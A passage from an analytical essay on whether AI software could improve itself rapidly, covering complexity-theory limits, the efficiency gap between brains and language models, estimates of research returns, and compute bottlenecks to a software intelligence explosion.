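Trying every possibility becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Each further choice doubles the time, so a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more choices in the same time. If finding a better AI design were a search like this, even huge gains in intelligence would soon bring almost no further progress, which is the most sceptical of the positions Yudkowsky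 set out.

But NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no method can solve an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but some methods could still be fast on most of the inputs people care about. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a neural network with three units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers still train networks with trillions of weights, because they don't need perfect weights and nobody picks the training data to be as hard to fit as possible. SAT is also NP-hard, yet modern solvers finished nearly all the problems in Fichte and colleagues' test.

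An AI designer only needs to find a design better than the last one, which may be much easier than finding the best possible design. The typical difficulty of finding a better design matters more than the worst-case difficulty, and complexity theory has no theorem about how hard it typically is.

### The limits that fell in October 2026

Even the worst-case limits were less certain than they seemed. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, noted that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for SAT and related problems still took exponential time in the worst case and were barely better than trying every possible solution. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed that exponential time was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables.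 It states that for some number ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps. If it is true, better algorithms might reduce 2ⁿ steps to 2^(0.4n) or 2^(0.3n), but they could not keep reducing the multiplier of n towards zero.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by their AI models, that refutes the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the number of steps as

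2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The O notation allows for a constant factor. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. The coefficient of n eventually falls below any fixed ε, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly.

The algorithms have no practical use, as both companies state in their papers. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT problems only above about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Improvements to the algorithm lowered the estimate to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, but the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin also calculated that no algorithm of the same general type, however well tuned,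 could beat the older ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive hundreds of other limits. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these still hold, almost unchanged, under a slightly weaker assumption from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. One applies to finding a route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once and returns to the start. The old hypothesis implied that the exponent had to grow at least as fast as n^0.5, while the weaker assumption implies only that it can't grow as slowly as n^0.49 or any other power below a half.

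Other supposed limits were wrong. The Cluster Editing problem is to split a network into separate groups, with all members of each group linked to each other, by adding or removing at most k links. For more than a decade, the fastest algorithm took a number of steps that grew as 1.62ᵏ. Two researchers had conjectured that a method faster than any such exponential existed, but others showed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled it out. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) uses that refutation to prove that the conjecture was right.

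*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the gain is not known to carry over to hard problems whose solution must form a single connected network. The natural way to turn such a problem into 3-SAT multiplies the number of variables by about log n, which more than cancels the saving.

Two other standard assumptions were disproved in the same month. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and simple methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places on a map, which takes about n³ steps. Many researchers believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, simplifying and strengthening a proof by an unreleased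 Anthropic model. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the time, even if each step took no longer than before. The list would need about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers for the time to be halved.

These results weaken one argument for a nearby limit on AI software, Cannell's claim that evolution or AI researchers would probably have found any dramatically better approach by now. Computer scientists had similar grounds for believing these hypotheses, since people had tried for decades to refute them and would have become famous for succeeding. But the improvements are so small in practice that they don't suggest large useful gains remain to be found elsewhere. P versus NP is still open, and answering it would not by itself establish how good a mind could run on a given chip.

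### How much less efficiently do language models learn?

The brain gives a more direct comparison, because it is a working example of a system that learns to do science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that language models need roughly 100,000 times as much compute as people to learn as much. The paper takes its figure for a human lifetime of learning, 10²⁴ FLOP, from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. It assumes that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would be as capable as a person and would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much, if training runs kept growing at their historical rate.

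The figure for a human lifetime comes from multiplying Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Carlsmith's main method gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That range alone would put the gap anywhere from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10 million.

The GPT-6 figures were forecasts, and the training compute figure now looks too high. Today's largest training runs seem to use no more than about 10²⁷ FLOP. If a model trained with that much compute already matches a person, the gap is a factor of at most about 1,000. Whether such a model matches a person depends on the task. AI models can now refute conjectures that human experts could not settle for decades, but they still need far more practice than a person to learn many new skills.

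The gap in data looks even larger. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. That is about 200 million words over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. Patel adds that a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, while developers often have a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times in reinforcement learning.

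People also learn from what they see and touch. Patel estimates that counting this would raise a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would close much of the gap. But people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so most of this extra data can't be essential.

The brain's size might explain some of its data efficiency, since larger networks generally need less data to reach the same loss. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that the largest models have about 5 trillion weights. The previous section's loss formula has separate terms for network size and data, so we can use it to estimate how much size could help.

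In the 2022 study that produced the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind estimated the formula's exponents at 0.34 for network size (α) and 0.28 for data (β). When developers split compute optimally between the two, the network term is about 0.82 (β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large network would reduce the network term to zero, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is far too little to explain a gap of 50,000-fold or more. If the formula holds for much larger networks, making today's models bigger will not make them learn from as little data as people do.

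### Did evolution do the training?

The comparison may be unfair because a language model starts with random weights, while a baby inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has also already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* supports this reply with a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and making it hard to see which surfaces a player could stand on. People had finished the original game in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 with the main cues hidden. An AI that learned a similar game from scratch did about as well without most of these cues, because it had never relied on them. Much of people's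 advantage in the original game therefore came from what they already knew.

The experiment can't show whether that knowledge came from evolution or childhood, but the size of the genome suggests an answer. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four types, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up several terabytes. Only 1% to 2% of the letters code for proteins, many of which have nothing to do with the brain. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so even if the entire genome described them, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Evolution can't have set the strength of each synapse individually, the way training sets each weight in a language model.

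A small genome can still contribute a lot, just as a short computer program can draw a detailed picture. Foals walk within hours of birth, so their genes must specify some useful behaviour. Patel suggests that evolution mostly found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that nearly all the detailed learning happens within a lifetime.

If so, the evolution reply explains where people's learning efficiency came from, but the gap is just as important. It would mean that a learning algorithm much better than today's can fit in less than a gigabyte. The estimate of 100,000 counts neither the enormous number of lifetimes evolution used to find that algorithm nor the experiments engineers ran to develop language models.

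### How far beyond the brain?

The brain's efficiency is probably not the limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much room for improvement there will be once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They assume that training such a system will take about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they put the gap between 100 and a million times. They then list ways in which a system could learn more efficiently than a person:

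| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
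| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and synapses that can change using only nearby information. A brain also has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field, whereas an artificial network can use the same weights in many places at once.

Multiplying the gains in the table gives a total improvement of about 10⁴ to 10¹⁴ times. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10¹⁰ because 10¹⁴ seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and people raises the total room for improvement to 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would amount to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

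The figures describe how much more effective compute developers could get from a fixed amount of physical compute. They don't mean that developers could train the same system with that much less compute. If they did, the top figure would mean that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP could be reduced to 10¹² FLOP, which a single H100 chip performs in a thousandth of a second.

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty", and most entries in the table are guesses. If each of the seven gains were a third of what they assume, the product would be about 2,000 times smaller. They also note that the total would be far larger than any gain in the historical record. The largest they found was a hundredfold improvement over three years.

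The table also covers more than better algorithms. The first three rows are about what a mind learns from, and the last is about how minds work together. Only the other three are about the design of a single mind, and multiplying them gives a gain of 27 to 30,000 times. So even on these optimistic guesses, much of the improvement beyond the brain would come from better data.

### An ideal brain the size of a honeybee's

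The largest gain in the table depends on applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The rule is that a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text for each weight. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as weights and assume that a person takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ pieces. Under the rule, a network of that size should get 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces, about two million times as many, so the brain is far too large for the amount of data it learns from. The economist Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that a much smaller network trained on more data could reach the same loss with about 30,000 times less compute.

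Researcher James Tillman doubts this estimate in Forethought's November podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Taken literally, the estimate implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

There are good reasons to share that doubt. A honeybee has roughly a billion synapses, and it is hard to see how they could hold everything a scientist knows. Researchers derived the Chinchilla rule from transformers that predict text, and nobody has shown that it applies to brains. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks it probably doesn't apply even approximately, because the cortex seems to learn in a very different way. He adds that people often stop improving at a skill after enough practice, which would be surprising if their brains were mainly short of data.

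The estimate may still be partly right. Animals can't live for thousands of years to finish learning, so evolution would have favored brains that make the most of limited experience, even if they need much more compute. An AI developer with plenty of data could choose a smaller network. Even if this gain didn't exist at all, the other gains in the table would still multiply to between about 700 and a billion times, before any reduction for overlap. So the case for a distant limit doesn't depend entirely on the Chinchilla rule, but without the rule it depends even more on guesses.

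### Could human-level AI run on a gaming computer?

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't discovered yet and that would need far less compute than today's methods. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from that year could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as von Neumann. The estimate assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

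Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute but uses lower inputs, putting the number of spikes reaching synapses at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second and allowing one FLOP for each. A computer could probably manage with much less by running the brain's algorithm directly instead of imitating neurons. Byrnes compares this to copying an old games console. The Super Nintendo's processor ran at about 3 million cycles a second, and imitating it perfectly took a computer running about a thousand times faster, but much slower computers from the 1990s could play the same games with less faithful copies. Byrnes therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a generous upper limit. The graphics chip in question performs about 8 × 10¹³.

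Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which is what a person would accumulate by keeping 100 bits a second for 25 years. A reader then pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the chip's own memory can hold, but kept the 75% estimate.

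If Byrnes is right, training would also take little compute. A 20-year-old engineer's brain has been active for 20 years, which at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than one ten-thousandth of the compute used in today's largest training runs.

Byrnes acknowledged several ways the estimate could be wrong, the most likely being that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with much more compute. Cannell objected that using the brain's knowledge might take more calculation if it were stored in less memory, and expected training a human-level AI to take about 1,000 graphics chips instead of one.

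*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the brain's efficiency with data is poor evidence for an undiscovered algorithm. Prior knowledge and the brain's size explain part of the gap between brains and AI, and known techniques could close much of the rest. One is to have an AI learn a model of its environment and then practise inside that model. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. Another system, EfficientZero V2, scored above the human baseline on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each, though it did badly at some games that require much exploration.

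These techniques reduce the need for data mostly by using more compute, since the system has to simulate its imagined practice. If human-like learning always works this way, discovering how to do it would help when data are scarce but would not reduce the compute needed for training. The essay concludes that training a human-level AI would probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer graphics chip could supply.

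In a comment on the essay, Byrnes replied that imagined practice still counts as practice. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. A later version might have needed only 100 real games to learn the rules, but it would still have had to simulate the rest. People can't do the same on that scale, because someone replaying a game in their mind pays little attention to anything else. Byrnes also pointed out that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

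Byrnes's critic rightly points out that evidence of data efficiency isn't evidence of compute efficiency, but the brain appears to have both. Carlsmith's estimate covers everything the brain does, including any rehearsal that people aren't aware of. If it is roughly right, a lifetime of human learning takes at most about 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times less than today's largest training runs. Human-like learning could then require more compute than those runs only if chips are much worse than neurons at running the brain's algorithm. That is possible, since the brain's hardware and software evolved together, but nobody can test it without knowing the algorithm.

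## Could software improvement sustain itself without new hardware?

If AI software could still become a million times more efficient, AI systems doing their own research might take anywhere from a few years to centuries to achieve that. Each improvement would help them find the next one, but they would use up the easiest improvements first. Whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on which effect was stronger. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this before anyone had tried to measure it.

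### Hanson against Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts on whether AI could "foom", meaning improve itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries.

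Hanson thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to make software improvement sustain itself. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

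Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's results did too little to improve his team's next round of work because the team members, unlike an AI, couldn't redesign their own minds.

They also disagreed about how to make forecasts. Hanson trusted measured trends. He counted four occasions when growth sped up greatly, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that another was likely within about a century, after which the economy would double every week to month instead of about every 15 years. He pictured software copies of human brains, which companies could produce as fast as they could buy computers. He distrusted theories untested on familiar cases, and wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things".

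Yudkowsky replied that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Chips doubled in speed about every 18 months while human engineers designed them. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, they would think twice as fast after each doubling, so the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, and the one after that 4.5. Taken literally, this calculation implies that chips would become infinitely fast after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe that, but he thought it showed that a trend set by human engineers was a poor guide to what much faster engineers would do.

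Yudkowsky thought that better-designed minds were worth more than larger or faster ones, and that copying human minds was the least valuable use of extra computing power. A hundred people usually can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten years, because some work has to happen in order. And no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. The chimpanzee example supports ranking number last, but it is weaker evidence that design matters more than size, because human brains are also nearly four times as large as chimpanzee brains.

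Hanson replied that he had left these effects out of his formal model but didn't consider them negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought omitting them still made Hanson's forecasts too low. He added that people who rely on past trends each choose a different one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing power, Hanson used earlier jumps in economic growth, and an online critic used the failure of all past predictions of a new world. But Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

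Both criticisms seem right. Hanson had numbers but little reason to expect the old pattern to hold once machines were doing the research, and Yudkowsky didn't quantify his argument. Later researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by putting measured trends into a simple model of how research produces better software.

### When does one improvement pay for the next?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

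If the three doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up even though each doubling is still harder to achieve than the last. If this pattern continued, software would become infinitely good after eight months, so the pattern would have to break down as software approached its limit.

The number r describes both cases. Let S be the efficiency of the software and R the total research done so far. If r stays constant, then

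S ∝ R^r

To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research on fixed chips, each doubling also provides twice as many researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the example with 2, 6 and 18 papers, r is about 0.63, and in the faster one it is about 1.7.

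Small differences in r have large effects. The table shows how long ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |

Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year if full automation cut the time for the first doubling to one month.

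The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider this too optimistic, because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work and an AI workforce would have to share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. They replace the factor with 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their middle estimate for p is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%.

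With that value, ten doublings would take 39 months if r is 2, 52 months if r is 1.2 and nearly eight years if r is 0.7. The threshold is still 1, but being slightly above or below it matters much less. With an r of 1.2, progress would speed up but not explosively, and the tenth doubling would still take more than four months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from work done by people. If software efficiency doubled three times while total research doubled twice, r was 1.5.

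The best data come from the chess program Stockfish. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Ege Erdil and colleagues measured research by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran. They converted each gain in playing strength into the extra compute that would have produced the same gain. They estimated r at 0.83, with a range that extends slightly above 1.

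Epoch AI also made estimates for four other kinds of software, measuring research by the number of people publishing relevant papers. Forethought reports these estimates as 1.1 for linear optimisation, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Each depends on a single average rate of progress, so Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result. All five estimates, including the one for chess, are far above Epoch AI's estimate of 0.25 for the US economy, which suggests that software research is unusually productive.

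Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it to describe AI that does all its own research. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training lets developers build more capable models, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains on ever larger machines. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limit.

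The result depends heavily on judgement. Without the initial doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. They also expect full automation to make software progress about eight times faster at first. From these assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would produce at least three years' worth of AI progress within a year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth.

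In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a simpler calculation for leading AI companies. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists two more estimates, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025.

| Source | Field | Estimate of r | Range |
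|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fully automated AI research | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | 1 | none given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not independent, because several use the same data on computer vision and most use the same model of how research works. The language-model estimate is the only one whose whole range is clearly above 1, and it depends on counts of published papers.

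### Why the measurements are poor

Counting papers in one field misses relevant research from other fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a network's layers, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research. A count of language papers would leave out that research. Counting staff at AI companies misses academics and includes people who do no research.

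AI itself is also becoming a research input. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this input out of their estimate because outsiders don't know how much AI companies spend on it. If the amount is already large, research inputs have grown faster than they assumed, and r is lower than they estimated.

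Estimates of r depend heavily on which research inputs are counted. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI estimates that software becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year while staff numbers at leading AI companies grow 2.4 times. Dividing the doublings in efficiency by the doublings in staff gives an r of 1.07. Including the growth in chips for experiments as a research input lowers r to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only 23% a year, and using that figure instead raises r to 4.4.

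Estimates of software progress vary even more, with published rates for language models ranging from 1.6 to 60 times a year. Assuming the same growth in staff, these rates would imply an r between 0.5 and 4.8.

Researchers also often measure the wrong kind of efficiency for this question. The number of automated researchers a company can run on its chips depends on how much compute each one uses. But the computer vision estimate measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a system needs. Needing less data doesn't by itself let a company run more copies.

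Most of the higher estimates also count gains that depended on larger training runs as software gains. If Tadepalli had counted only the 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that didn't depend on scale, the estimate of r would have been about 0.1. That is probably too low, because a company with today's enormous computers could still invent methods that work best at that scale.

### Capability and efficiency

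An r of 1 is the right threshold only if AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the research done. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition that applies while people still do some of the research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On past trends, making software 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration when r is 1, those 6.5 points would have to make research about 2.7 times more productive, a gain of about 15% per point.

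A rough estimate based on engineers' reports is that each point has recently made research about 9% more productive. At that rate, 6.5 points would make research only 1.8 times as productive, so software improvement would not sustain itself. The 9% figure is very uncertain, though, and seems to be rising.

Tadepalli criticises the usual estimates of r for treating a better researcher as equivalent to some larger number of worse ones. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chimpanzees. Tadepalli's model avoids the problem by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

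Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour can't make it more than ten times faster, because people must still do their tenth of the work. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, which puts the ceiling at about 370 times. Better efficiency brings research closer to that ceiling, but only better capability raises it.

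Making AI more capable isn't enough to sustain progress either. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips for AI to do the work of another 1,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, the company can do at most twice as much research as its staff could alone. Spreading the same compute over more tasks doesn't add to the total, so progress slows as improvements get harder to find.

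An explosion in this model therefore requires both the efficiency return and the capability return to be above 1. The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 calculated above, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

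These figures give a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. At a return of 3.45, the ceiling rises about 11-fold each time total research doubles, far more than the twofold rise needed to keep progress from slowing.

The 60% estimate depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Many research projects take months, and METR's tasks are tidier than real work because a computer can score them. If Tadepalli had included every task longer than an hour, each doubling would have covered only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return would have fallen to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold but by a much smaller margin.

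Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. The returns to efficiency and capability were both above 1, the level needed for an explosion, in 49% of them. Only the return to efficiency was too low in 37%, only the return to capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges of values, which were chosen to cover the published evidence, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

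A more robust result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by just over 6% would prevent an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved.

Measuring the rate of efficiency progress would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the other five quantities together would remove 24%. Of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

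The most useful measurement would be how quickly the compute needed to run leading AI systems at a fixed level of performance is falling. Outsiders have to infer this from prices, but AI companies could measure it directly because they know how much compute their models use.

The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and never reaches full automation. It also treats an AI with better scientific judgement than any human as only a more efficient worker. This simplification could make an explosion look less likely than it is, if choosing better experiments matters more than running them efficiently.

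### A million researchers at once

All of these models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, even if each one adds less than the last. The formula has no maximum rate of progress. With Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for p, progress would be 8 times as fast with a thousand times as many researchers, and 63 times as fast with a million times as many.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit at any given time to how fast research can advance, however many researchers work in parallel. Two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would, whereas two identical factories can make twice as many robots as one. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to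 find, install and test improvements, then use the results to plan the next round.

AI research has the same problem because many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips can run more experiments at once, but they don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell calls the methods for dividing and combining work "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

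If these methods improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions about r still hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. So in Trammell's model, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed chips.

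AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share every experimental record, which could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

This limit mainly affects gains from adding more researchers, which Yudkowsky ranked as the least valuable kind. A better-designed AI might choose its experiments more wisely and so need fewer of them. Dividing up the work would then matter less, though the AI would still have to wait for the experiments it ran.

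Hardly anyone has measured how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Beyond some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far researchers can raise that limit.

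## Would a fixed supply of chips hold software progress back?

The models in the previous section mostly count researchers, human or artificial, and leave out the experiments they run. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method will work without training a network with it, which takes chips. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold while its supply of chips stayed the same, the company would have far more ideas but no more capacity to test them.

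Better planning would help for a while, because researchers could stop failing experiments early and choose the others more carefully. But once they had made their experiments as efficient as possible, more researchers would add nothing, and progress would slow as each improvement took more experiments to find than the last. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't think it succeeds.

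### How fast could unlimited researchers go?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose ovens become 10% cheaper relative to bakers' wages. If bakeries then use about 20% more ovens per baker, σ is about 2, and if they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a bakery with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits production.

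For AI research, let L be research labour, K the compute available for experiments and Y the pace of software progress. A standard formula relates them:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight given to compute, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so ρ is negative when the inputs are complements. If K and L both start at 1, Y does too.

The case that people often cite comes from factories. In 2014, the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated σ for labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. With equal weights and K fixed at 1, the formula becomes

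Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. If this describes AI research, even an unlimited number of researchers could make software improve only about 5.7 times as fast as it does now. According to Epoch AI, a constraint as strong as the manufacturing estimate implies would be enough to end an explosion before software became ten times more efficient.

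The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, as this table of the pace of progress shows:

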